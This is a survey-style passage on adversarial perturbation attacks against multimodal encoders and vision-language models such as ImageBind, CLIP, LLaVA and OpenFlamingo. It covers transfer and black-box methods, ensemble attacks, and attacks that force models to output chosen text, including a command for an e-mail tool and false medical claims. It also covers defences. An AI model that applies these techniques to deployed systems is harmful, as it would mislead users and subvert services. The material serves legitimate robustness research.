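Zhang and colleagues conclude that one illusion compromises every present and future task, including tasks in modalities the attacker cannot use. Later evidence supports this for new tasks, but the attack carries over much less well to a modality it was not aimed at. In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, a different team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), perturbed images to match a text and then tested them against sounds of the same thing, such as a dog barking. In ImageBind the illusions matched the sounds only about 9% of the time. Because of the modality gap, an embedding can be very close to the word "dog" without being especially close to a bark.

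### Sound and heat

Illusions also work in sound, even though ImageBind's training data included no pairs of sounds and texts. Zhang and colleagues limited the change to each value of the sound input, as they had for pixels. ImageBind gave the false label to 67% of recordings at a limit of 0.01 and to all of them at 0.05. It had labelled 23% of unperturbed recordings correctly. When the aim was to match a recording to a false caption from a collection, the attack succeeded 48% of the time at 0.01 and 99% at 0.05.

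AudioCLIP gave the false label to 93% of recordings with a perturbation limit of only 0.005. Because ImageBind receives a spectrogram and AudioCLIP a waveform, the same limit allows different changes in each, so this result doesn't show that AudioCLIP is weaker than ImageBind.

Thermal images take slightly larger perturbations to attack. The test had only two labels, "person" and "street", so the false target was always the other label, and ImageBind misclassified 32% of images this way before any attack. That share rose to 39% with a perturbation of 1/255, 87% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rise is slower because thermal images start out less similar to their targets and have one channel instead of three, which gives the attacker a third as many values to change.

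Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, ran untargeted attacks on ImageBind and two similar encoders with AutoAttack. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, ImageBind's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 3.0% on images and from 57.1% to 6.9% on sounds. On thermal images it fell from 80.0% to 17.5%, and at 8/255 it was still 15.4%. The smaller drop on thermal images is more likely due to the attack getting stuck than to robustness. Liao and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four methods on thermal images, and Zhang and colleagues flipped all 100 thermal images in their sample at 8/255.

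Language models that take audio input have the same weakness. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) computed a universal perturbation that makes Qwen2-Audio produce chosen text for many recordings and speakers. They needed access to its audio encoder but not to the language model. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that take video, sound and text by changing only the sound. Attacks on the audio encoder's embeddings worked better than attacks on later stages. One of these embedding attacks succeeded 89% of the time on the question set used to compute it, but only 13% of the time on questions about musical performances, and such perturbations did not work on models with other audio encoders.

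### Attacks without the encoder's weights

The results from Zhang and colleagues described so far all assume white-box access. They also tried all three black-box approaches, each with a budget of 16/255.

With one surrogate, an illusion's success depended almost entirely on the type of network. Illusions made on OpenCLIP's vision transformer (ViT) fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Illusions made on OpenCLIP's ResNet-50, an older convolutional design, fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time and never fooled ImageBind. Illusions computed on both surrogates at once fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time.

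These numbers are less impressive than they look. ImageBind's image encoder is itself a frozen OpenCLIP ViT, so the 100% may involve hardly any transfer at all. AudioCLIP started from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and the illusions fooled only a partly trained checkpoint that its developers provide for compatibility with CLIP. They did not transfer to the fully trained model. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8/255, the original attack carried over from an OpenCLIP ViT to ImageBind only 30% of the time, and from a ResNet-50 28% of the time, with no sharp divide between architectures. The smaller budget explains some of the difference. Their ViT was probably also a different network from the one inside ImageBind. (What makes perturbations transfer in general is the subject of a later section.)

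An attacker without surrogates can change the picture at random, query the encoder and keep the changes that help. After about 19,000 queries per picture on average, this fooled ImageBind's zero-shot classification 98% of the time. The similarity to the false label was only 0.26, slightly below that of a genuine pair, but that was enough to outrank the other labels. Generation requires a closer match than classification. BindDiffusion never produced the target from these pictures, but with 100,000 queries the similarity rose to 0.37, and 38% of the generated images showed the target.

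The most realistic test was on Titan, a commercial embedding model whose design Amazon keeps secret. An attack using only queries made Titan match 30% of the pictures to the attacker's chosen label. Starting the search from illusions made on open models raised this to 42%, at a cost of about a dollar per picture. Only 3% of those illusions had worked without further queries. The test used 50 pictures, so the improvement amounts to six pictures and could be partly luck. Still, matching 21 of the 50 to a specific false label is a clear result against a system the researchers couldn't inspect. They suggest that Titan may be partly based on CLIP, or that their method also works on unrelated encoders, but the test doesn't show which explanation is right.

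### Aiming at a picture instead of a caption

Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, try to avoid the modality gap. Their attack, CrossFire, uses an image generator to turn the target text into a picture, then moves the victim picture's embedding towards that of the generated picture. They illustrate why this should help with an example from ImageBind, where a real photograph of a tiger has a similarity of 0.67 with a generated picture of a tiger but only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger".

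They used that one phrase as the target for every picture. At a limit of 16/255 on ImageNet, 98% of the images that BindDiffusion generated from CrossFire's pictures were classified as tigers, and 87% of PandaGPT's descriptions contained the word "tiger". The original illusion attack reached 51% and 47% in the same test. With sounds, at a limit of 0.05 on the AudioCaps recordings, CrossFire reached 94% and 86%, against 76% and 51% for the illusion attack. The scoring was lenient because the classifier chose among only ten animals. CrossFire did much worse with the two-element target "A dog is playing ball", with both elements appearing in 56% of images and 14% of descriptions.

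Dou and colleagues also report a black-box test in which the attacker used ImageBind and the victim used OpenCLIP. CrossFire still succeeded on 92% of images. The original attack succeeded on 50%, almost exactly its white-box result, as one would expect if the two image encoders are the same network.

In matching tasks the order reverses, and the original attack does better than CrossFire. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on ImageBind and two similar encoders, LanguageBind and One-PEACE. In zero-shot classification, the original attack succeeded 93% of the time on average and CrossFire 35%. In search, where the perturbed picture has to rank first for a text query, the original attack averaged 46% and CrossFire 0%. The modality gap explains both sets of results. CrossFire moves a picture to where real tiger pictures are, which suits a generator. But the picture is then only about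 as similar to the query as real tiger pictures are, so it has no advantage in the ranking. The original attack, when aimed at text, moves the picture out of the region of ordinary pictures, and it can then be more similar to the query than any of them.

### Exact words and whole topics

An attacker who aims at one sentence has to guess what the user will type. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show an illusion made for "A photo of an elephant" that ranks first for exactly those words but far lower for "A walking elephant". In a test with ImageBind where the attacker knew only that the query would contain the word "boat", the original attack ranked its picture first 12.5% of the time. For sounds, the original paper had reported 48% success on exact captions from AudioCaps at a perturbation limit of 0.01. At the same limit, success on unseen captions about the same subject was zero.

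Their remedy, the Proxy Targeted Attack, replaces the single target with an average over n plausible texts tⱼ. It can also keep the result close to m ordinary pictures xᵢ of the target subject:

L = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(tⱼ) ) + α · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ(xᵢ) ‖

The first part makes the attack less sensitive to wording. Using several dozen texts raised success in the "boat" test from 12.5% to 70%, and in the sound test from zero to 66%. The second part, weighted by α, helps the attack evade detection. An ordinary illusion is easy to spot because its embedding lies among those of texts, far from those of normal pictures. On ImageNet classification with ImageBind, simple outlier detectors cut the original attack's success from 77% to 0.4%, but the Proxy Targeted Attack's only from 94% to 78%. In a simplified version of the problem, matching the target and evading detection provably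 conflict, and an attacker who keeps the embedding among those of pictures gives up more similarity to the target as the modality gap widens.

A perturbed image can also be made to match many unrelated captions at once. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) perturbed a picture to bring its embedding close to the mean embedding of 100 random captions. In a search over 5,000 photographs, one such picture was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions, while no ordinary photograph was the top result for more than 102. The modality gap probably explains this as well, since captions occupy one region of the embedding space and a picture placed in the middle of that region can be closer to most of them than their own photographs are.

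### JPEG compression and other defences

Saving an image as a JPEG discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their illusions before encoding them, success fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP. They then added a smooth approximation of JPEG compression to the optimisation, so that the gradient accounted for it. Success after compression rose to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

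The defence still weakens the attack. The new illusions had a similarity of only 0.40 with their targets in ImageBind, which is enough for classification. Zhang and colleagues did not test these illusions on image generation, but their query attack, with a similarity of 0.37, had steered only 38% of generated images, so a generator behind a JPEG filter may be harder to fool.

They also tried to detect illusions by altering copies of an image, such as by blurring, flipping or compressing them, and checking whether the embeddings stayed similar. The average similarity between an image and its copies was 0.88 for unperturbed images and 0.37 for illusions, which makes the illusions easy to detect. For the JPEG-resistant illusions it was 0.78, too close to the normal range for a simple threshold to separate them reliably.

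Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, redraw each incoming image ten times with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it with some random variation. They then use the label that most of the copies produce. In the BindDiffusion test, the attacker's success rate fell from 62% to 0%, and the method recovered the true label 43% of the time, about as often as without any attack. Plain JPEG compression also reduced the attacker's success rate to 0% but recovered the true label only 25% of the time. The redrawing added less than 2% to the running time.

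Akbarian and colleagues also let the attacker optimise through the autoencoder. After 3,000 steps, most attempts had a similarity to the target below 0.19. They attribute this partly to disrupted gradients, which a better attack can often work around. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built such an attack against DiffPure, a purifier that cleans images with a diffusion model. It accounted for DiffPure's randomness and blocked gradients, and succeeded 68% of the time on LanguageBind. This doesn't refute the autoencoder result, because the purifiers and encoders differ, but the autoencoder needs to be tested against a similar attack before anyone relies on it.

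Liao and colleagues change the model instead, using perturbed inputs to train a small network on top of the frozen encoder. On UniBind, a relative of ImageBind, one version raised image accuracy at 2/255 from 4.0% to 14.5% with almost no loss on clean images. Their much higher thermal results can't be valid measures of robustness. With another version, thermal accuracy rose from 74.5% on clean images to 93.0% at 2/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, including none.

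*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) retrains LanguageBind's encoders. Image accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 9.1% to 56.8%, and clean accuracy stayed around 75%. For sound, accuracy under attack rose from 19.5% to 41.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 88.5%. Thermal accuracy was 90% with and without attack, but Lu tested the final models on at most ten examples per class. The thermal dataset has two classes, so 90% means 18 out of 20 images.

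## What happens to systems built on a vulnerable encoder?

A chatbot built on CLIP gets all its information about a picture from CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA, the language model receives the picture as H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's grid of feature vectors and W is the connecting matrix. A perturbation that changes Z by ΔZ therefore changes the language model's input by W · ΔZ.

The connecting layer could in principle absorb such a change. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, show that a single matrix like LLaVA's does not:

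‖W · ΔZ‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖

Here σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W, which is the smallest factor by which W scales the length of any vector. W turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, so it can preserve every direction. Mei and colleagues measured σ_min(W) at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5, which would mean that any change in the features keeps at least 59% of its length. This isn't a strict guarantee, because LLaVA-1.5 has two connecting layers with a nonlinear step between them. But the changes measured before and after the connecting layers grew together as the budget increased.

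The language model can't correct the encoder's error, because its answer depends on the picture only through H. If a perturbed photograph of a dog gives the same H as a real photograph of a cat, the language model must treat the two alike, however capable it is. In practice the match is rarely exact, and H may still contain some scrambled information about the dog. But the language model learned to interpret the features of ordinary pictures, and it wasn't trained to recover information scrambled in this way.

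OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Google DeepMind's Flamingo model, connects the parts differently. Extra layers in its language model compare the text so far with the image features and mix in a weighted average of those features. The average can only contain what the encoder supplied, so the same argument applies. Both systems write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake affects the rest of the sentence.

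### Wrong captions and chosen sentences

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, ran the first version of the tests that researchers now use on these systems. They had white-box access to all of OpenFlamingo and worked with the loss

L = − Σₗ log p( yₗ | y₁ … yₗ₋₁, x + δ )

which is high when the model finds the text y unlikely. An untargeted attack takes a correct caption as y and maximises the loss. A targeted attack takes the attacker's sentence as y and minimises it.

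CIDEr scores a caption by counting the word sequences it shares with human captions of the same picture, giving rarer sequences more weight. The lowest possible score is 0, and good models can exceed 100. Human captions assigned to the wrong pictures at random score about 3. On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score fell from 84.0 to 9.6 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and to 1.7 with a budget of 4/255, which is lower than the score for randomly assigned captions.

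Targeted attacks took more work. With "Please reset your password" as the target, Schlarmann and Hein got the exact sentence on 52% of pictures at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. For a longer sentence about vaccine side effects, the rates were 4% at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255. Computing time partly limited the success rate. In a separate test on 100 pictures at 1/255, success rose from 12% after 100 rounds of optimisation to 83% after 5,000.

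Schlarmann and colleagues repeated the untargeted test a year later with a stronger attack. It tried several correct captions or answers in turn and used the heaviest computation only on pictures where earlier attempts had failed. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 both used the original CLIP ViT-L/14.

| System | Budget | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
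| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2/255 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.25 |
| OpenFlamingo | none | 79.7 | 60.1 | 23.8 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| OpenFlamingo | 2/255 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The first two tests use CIDEr scores, while TextVQA and VQAv2, which consist of questions about pictures, use accuracy in per cent. The average mixes the two units, so it is useful only for comparing a system with itself.

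In a targeted attack on LLaVA-1.5, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the model output each of six chosen sentences on 25 pictures. The sentences included false medical and financial claims, a web link and a command for an e-mail tool. With perturbations of 2/255, LLaVA produced the chosen sentence word for word in all 150 trials, but it never did so with CLIP encoders trained to resist perturbations. The attack used 10,000 iterations per picture and worked much less often with 500, so a weak test can easily make a vulnerable system look safe. Perturbed images can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

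### One encoder, two chatbots

Pictures perturbed to fool OpenFlamingo also fool LLaVA-1.5, and vice versa, even though the two systems have different language models (MPT and Vicuna) and different connecting layers. This suggests that the weakness is not in those parts. When Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed COCO pictures against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA, its caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Pictures perturbed against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Most of the damage carried over, though the attacks lost some strength. Pictures perturbed against LLaVA itself lowered its score to 3.1.

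Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 alone, then tested them on systems that use this encoder and systems that use others. At 8/255, the perturbations reduced the caption scores of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use it, to 3.7 and 3.6. Among the systems with other encoders, even at 16/255, twice that budget, Qwen-VL's score fell only from 138.5 to 131.2 and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9, though MiniGPT-4's fell from 96.7 to 55.2. Perturbations can therefore carry over to systems with a different encoder, but they do far more damage when the encoder is shared.

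### Leaving the language model out of the attack

An attacker who wants any wrong output, rather than a specific one, hardly needs the language model. *VEAttack* perturbs an image to minimise the cosine similarity between the encoder's patch features before and after the perturbation, without using a caption, question or label. With perturbations of up to 4/255, it lowered the average COCO caption score across OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 104.8 to 5.8.

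Testing with attacks designed for CLIP as a classifier underestimates the danger to a chatbot built on it, because the two use different encoder outputs. CLIP produces one summary vector, used for zero-shot classification, and a separate vector for each patch of the picture. LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues found that, at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score fell to 25.5 when they attacked only the summary vector and to 7.1 when they attacked the patch vectors.

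Adding the language model's internal states to the attack didn't lower the caption score on COCO any further (7.3 instead of 7.1). On Flickr30k the score fell from 6.3 to 5.4, but the computation took more than three times as long. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) likewise reports that attacks through the encoder alone are effective on several vision-language models and need much less memory and time.

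The next table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 at 4/255 when the attacker prepares for one task and the user asks for another. In the middle three rows, the attacker had access to the whole model and optimised the perturbation against the correct outputs for a single task.

| Perturbation computed for | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
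| VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| Encoder only, no task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

The encoder-only attack was more effective than every perturbation made for a different task, and on captions it also beat the one made for captions. On the two question sets, it was weaker than a dedicated attack. A stronger white-box method than the one in the table lowered the caption score to 3.1, so full access still helps somewhat.

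### Why answers survive better than captions

Encoder-only attacks consistently harm question answering less than captioning. Mei and colleagues suggest that LLaVA relies more on the wording of the prompt when it answers questions. It gave 47% of its attention to the user's instruction when answering questions and 35% when writing captions. Its attention to the image was 8% and 10% respectively, a small difference on which to base an explanation.

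Guessing probably explains more of the difference between question answering and captioning. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked the SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, Google's vision-language model, without targeting the language model. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on open questions, such as what an object is. A model that can't interpret the image can still guess many yes-or-no answers correctly, and questions often hint at their answers, but a model writing a caption gets no such hint.

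None of this protects the system from an attacker who targets its answers. In Schlarmann and colleagues' white-box test, VQAv2 accuracy fell to 2.9%, far below what guessing would give, because the attack could change each answer to a wrong one.

### Segmentation, detection and search

Encoders also feed systems that have nothing to do with chat. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked more than 20 models built on CLIP, covering segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. Their method, patch representation misalignment, minimises

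L = Σₗ Σₚ cos( fₗ,ₚ(x), fₗ,ₚ(x + δ) )

where fₗ,ₚ is the vector for patch p at layer l of the encoder. The sum covers every layer and every patch because the attacker doesn't know which layer the victim reads or which part of the picture will matter to the task. Attacking all layers worked better than attacking only the last or a single middle one.

Hu and colleagues computed each perturbation once, at 8/255, on a publicly available CLIP encoder. SAN, a segmentation model with the same type of encoder, fell from 54.1 to 6.1 on a measure of how well its predicted regions overlap the true ones. Object detectors kept 29% of their score on classes from their own training and 14% on new classes. That gap makes sense because a detector relies only on CLIP to recognize new classes.

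The captioning models in this test used a different CLIP encoder from the attacker's, and LLaVA's captioning score fell only from 106.9 to 57.0. Question-answering accuracy fell to 67% of its original level on average. Mei and colleagues damaged LLaVA's captions far more, with half the perturbation budget, when they had access to LLaVA's own encoder.

Different systems often made the same mistake. In one example, Hu and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog, and most of the models then reported a person in it. LLaVA described "a dog with a human face". Two systems built on CLIP can therefore agree on something false, which makes one less useful as a check on the other than it would be if their errors were random.

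The same approach works on encoders that learned without captions. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which fed separate small networks for classification and segmentation. They fixed the root-mean-square size of the perturbation at about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. A perturbation aimed at the patch features reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. One made specifically for segmentation lowered that score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%.

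The attacks damaged image search just as badly. On a test of finding photographs of the same building, average precision on the easy queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% for the small DINOv2 and from 85.2% to 7.4% for the largest, which has over a billion parameters. Even 7.4% is too low to be useful for search. On classification and segmentation, Pulfer and colleagues also found that their attacks worked better against smaller encoders, which they attribute to those encoders' features having fewer dimensions.

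These attacks on DINOv2 only move the features away from their original values. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) extends the idea to outputs the attacker chooses and reports success on encoders trained with ten self-supervised methods, without access to the downstream task or its data.

### Attacking where the encoder looks

A transformer encoder repeatedly updates each patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches. The weights form its attention matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is how much patch j contributes to patch i. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, choose the perturbation that minimises the average of

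Aᵢⱼ(x) · Aᵢⱼ(x + δ)

over all pairs of patches in the last layer. The product is small when the perturbed picture has little weight where the original had much. Each row of weights must add up to 1, so the lost weight moves to patches that mattered less. Silva and colleagues can combine this loss with one that pushes the embedding away from its original position.

Attacking the embedding worked better than attacking attention for classification, succeeding 97.9% of the time at 2/255, compared with 86.4%. Attacking attention worked better when the output depended on where things were. At 8/255, the CIDEr score for captions from BLIP-2 (an earlier vision-language model) fell from 129 to 8 under the attention attack and to 19 under the embedding attack. For segmentation with a small DINOv2, the overlap score fell from 0.42 to 0.008 under the attention attack and to 0.026 under the embedding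 attack. For depth estimation, the attention attack had a slight advantage with the small DINOv2 and a clearer one with a larger model, but an attack designed for depth did much more harm than either.

This fits the result from *VEAttack*, since the attention loss acts on relations between patches, not the summary vector. In most cases the combined attack was about as effective as the stronger of the two, so an attacker who doesn't know the task can use both with little loss of effectiveness.

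### When the link weakens

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions for a system to inherit an encoder's vulnerability. A perturbation made on a public encoder must also change the features that the target system's encoder produces, and that change must then alter the text the language model generates.

The first condition can fail if the developer has fine-tuned the encoder, but the kind of fine-tuning matters. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned each of three public encoders on ImageNet in two ways. One was LoRA, a popular method that takes relatively little compute, keeps the original weights and adds small trainable matrices. The other updated all the weights. They then attacked the fine-tuned encoders with perturbations computed on the public versions, in a test with ten easy classes.

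| Encoder | No fine-tuning | LoRA | All weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

After LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy under attack was barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Updating all the weights stopped most of the attacks, but these used perturbations computed for the original weights. An attacker who obtains the new weights can compute new perturbations, and ordinary fine-tuning does not make those harder to find.

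*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports over 20,000 transfer comparisons on image models fine-tuned from public encoders. An attacker with only the public weights did as well as one who knew everything about the victim's training except its final weights, and came close to white-box results. The encoders include a convolutional ResNet-50, whereas Pulfer and colleagues tested transformers. The amount of fine-tuning may also differ, and light fine-tuning would leave the weights close to the public ones. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also addresses attacks that survive fine-tuning, with a defence applied during fine-tuning.

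Developers of multimodal models now often update the encoder instead of freezing it, so the finished system should inherit less of the encoder's vulnerability. It's hard to say how much less, because Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers, not vision-language models. A developer who relies on fine-tuning for protection should test the finished system with perturbations computed on the public encoder.

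The second condition can fail even when the encoder's features change. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the 20% of patches that CLIP ViT-L weights most heavily with the 20% that LLaVA weights most heavily while generating text. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.112, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections. Patches chosen for their relevance to a description of the picture overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223, and hiding them removed more of the caption's key words than hiding the same number at random. An attack that mainly alters the background can therefore change the encoder's features a great deal and still leave the caption mostly right.

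## When does a perturbation made on one model fool another?

A perturbation computed on a surrogate model fools a victim model if both respond in a similar way to the same small changes in a picture. Let g be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, and h the gradient of the victim's. If the attacker moves the picture a short distance r along g, the victim's loss rises by about

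r · ‖h‖ · cos(g, h)

An attacker with access to the victim would instead move along the victim's gradient h and gain r · ‖h‖. The cosine between the two gradients is therefore the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

A perturbation can fool a second model even if only a small share of its effect transfers. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. If the gradients of two models have a cosine of 0.1, a transferred perturbation has a tenth of the white-box effect, which is still about 39 times the effect of random noise of the same length. Undefended encoders fail at such small perturbation budgets that a fraction of the white-box effect is often enough.

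### Why two models share a weakness

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the data. Classifiers trained on different samples of a dataset will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one classifier also reverses them for the others.

Li and colleagues found, however, that such features are much less useful to models trained in other ways. Perturbations should therefore transfer worst between models trained differently.

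Results in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) fit that prediction. They ran three earlier targeted attacks against a range of ImageNet classifiers. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the surrogate, the attacks had average success rates of 41%, 65% and 67%. With CLIP as the surrogate, the rates were 9%, 11% and 28%. CLIP differs from the ResNet-50 in training data and architecture as well as training method, so the test doesn't show which difference matters most.

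Architecture certainly plays a part. In the same comparison, one attack computed on the ResNet-50 succeeded 94.5% of the time against DenseNets, which are also convolutional, and 26.5% against vision transformers. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on convolutional CLIP encoders worked poorly on transformer ones, while those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. (In the first ImageBind tests, which required one chosen label, there was almost no transfer in either direction.)

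### Overfitting to the surrogate

The attacker optimises the perturbation against one model, the surrogate, and the perturbation can overfit that model much as a classifier can overfit its training set. When this happens, the loss on the surrogate keeps improving but the perturbation gets no better at fooling other models.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much success an attack loses when it is used on a different model, in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on a transformer version of CLIP and tested whether four models could still find the right caption for each picture. An attack counted as successful if the right caption ranked first before the attack but not after it. ALBEF and TCL are earlier models in which the image and text parts interact more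 closely than in CLIP.

| Attack computed on CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) | TCL | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 69.6% | 13.5% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Best earlier transfer attack | 99.9% | 79.3% | 50.3% | 51.8% |
| Yu and colleagues' attack | 100% | 83.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

To find out what fails to transfer, Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on images with almost no content, such as random noise or the dataset's average image, and added them to real photographs. These perturbations still fooled the surrogate, but they weakened more on ALBEF and TCL than perturbations computed on the photographs themselves. Part of an ordinary perturbation therefore exploits quirks of the surrogate that have little to do with the picture.

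Their attack removes some of that part. If g is the gradient computed with the ordinary perturbation and b is the gradient computed with the one from the empty image, the attack reduces the component of g that points along b. The table overstates the benefit of this step, because the attack also changes one word of the caption, which plain PGD does not. The best earlier attack is a fairer comparison, and the improvement over it on ALBEF is about ten points. The correction can hurt when the two models are closely related. Attacks made on TCL succeeded against ALBEF 93.4% of the time, against 98.7% for an earlier method, perhaps because the component it reduces was useful against both models.

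Encoders also rely on different parts of the picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of patches that SigLIP weights most heavily with the top 20% for each of two CLIP encoders. The overlaps were 0.156 and 0.095, while random selections would give 0.111. A perturbation concentrated on the patches one encoder relies on can therefore miss those that another uses. Their attack puts more of the change into regions that match a description of the picture. Computed on a single CLIP encoder with an average budget of 8/255, it changed captions enough to count as a success 55.4% of the time on LLaVA, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. The best earlier attack reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%.

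More optimisation can make a perturbation transfer less well. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined attacks that alter the text, then the image, then the text again. They dropped the last stage, used the image to choose which word to replace, and ignored words unrelated to the image when computing the perturbation. On a standard retrieval test, transfer improved by 8% to 15% over the best earlier method, in about 36% of the time. Simplicity alone doesn't account for the gain, because they also used an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, where small differences between models matter less. But in early trials, more elaborate loss functions had mainly raised success on the surrogate model and done little for transfer, which is consistent with overfitting.

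### Averaging over several surrogates

The most direct remedy for overfitting is to use more than one surrogate. For k models f₁ to fₖ and a chosen wrong label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ L( fᵢ(x + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats transfer between models as a learning problem in which the surrogates are the training examples and the victim is the test example. The attacker wants to minimise the average loss over all the models that might be the victim, and the k surrogates are a sample of those models.

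A simplified calculation shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose that all models have gradients of the same length and that any two of those gradients have a cosine of c. The average of k surrogate gradients then has a cosine with the gradient of an unseen model of

c · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

With c = 0.1, this rises from 0.10 for one surrogate to 0.25 for 16, 0.28 for 32 and 0.30 for 64. It can't exceed √c, or about 0.32. Averaging keeps what the surrogates have in common and cancels much of the rest, so most of the benefit comes from the first few models. If the victim has nothing in common with the surrogates, adding more surrogates doesn't help.

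Liu and colleagues tested ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers against seven others, with a budget of 8/255. The success rate grew roughly as

success = α · log k + C

so each doubling of the ensemble added about the same number of percentage points. The trend must flatten before it reaches 100%. It also held when the victims were vision-language models, though the slope α varied a great deal between them. Liu and colleagues give a proof that the attacker's loss approaches the best achievable value in proportion to 1/k. The proof assumes independently drawn surrogates, which these were not, since developers had trained them all on ImageNet. The fitted curve is therefore an empirical result.

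When Liu and colleagues used a standard optimiser, the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled as the ensemble grew, until their average was close to zero and the attack stopped making progress. Optimisers that favour directions shared by the surrogates' gradients avoided this.

The surrogates should also differ from one another. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, split the expected squared loss over all possible victims into two parts:

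average of (f(x) − y)² = (average of f(x) − y)² + variance of f(x)

Here y is the correct answer, so a larger loss means a more successful attack. Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. The formula is the usual division of squared error into bias and variance, which holds for any picture, perturbed or not, and an attacker can't use it alone to choose surrogates. Yao and colleagues also derive a limit on how far a perturbation can fall short of the most transferable one. The limit gets tighter with more surrogates and, where overfitting is a problem, with simpler ones. Their experiments with 54 models support the advice to use many varied surrogates, but vulnerability and diversity trade off, so an attacker can't maximise both.

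### Varying the picture

The other general remedy changes the input instead of the model. At each step, the attacker resizes, shifts or otherwise alters the perturbed picture at random before computing the gradient. With A for the random alteration, the combined objective is

(1/k) Σᵢ average over A of L( fᵢ(A(x + δ)), y )

Yao and colleagues list random resizing and padding, downscaling and mixing pictures among the common alterations. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's grid of patches will fail under most of them, so the optimisation favours patterns that don't depend on such details. An attacker can combine these alterations with an ensemble, since the two methods address different kinds of overfitting.

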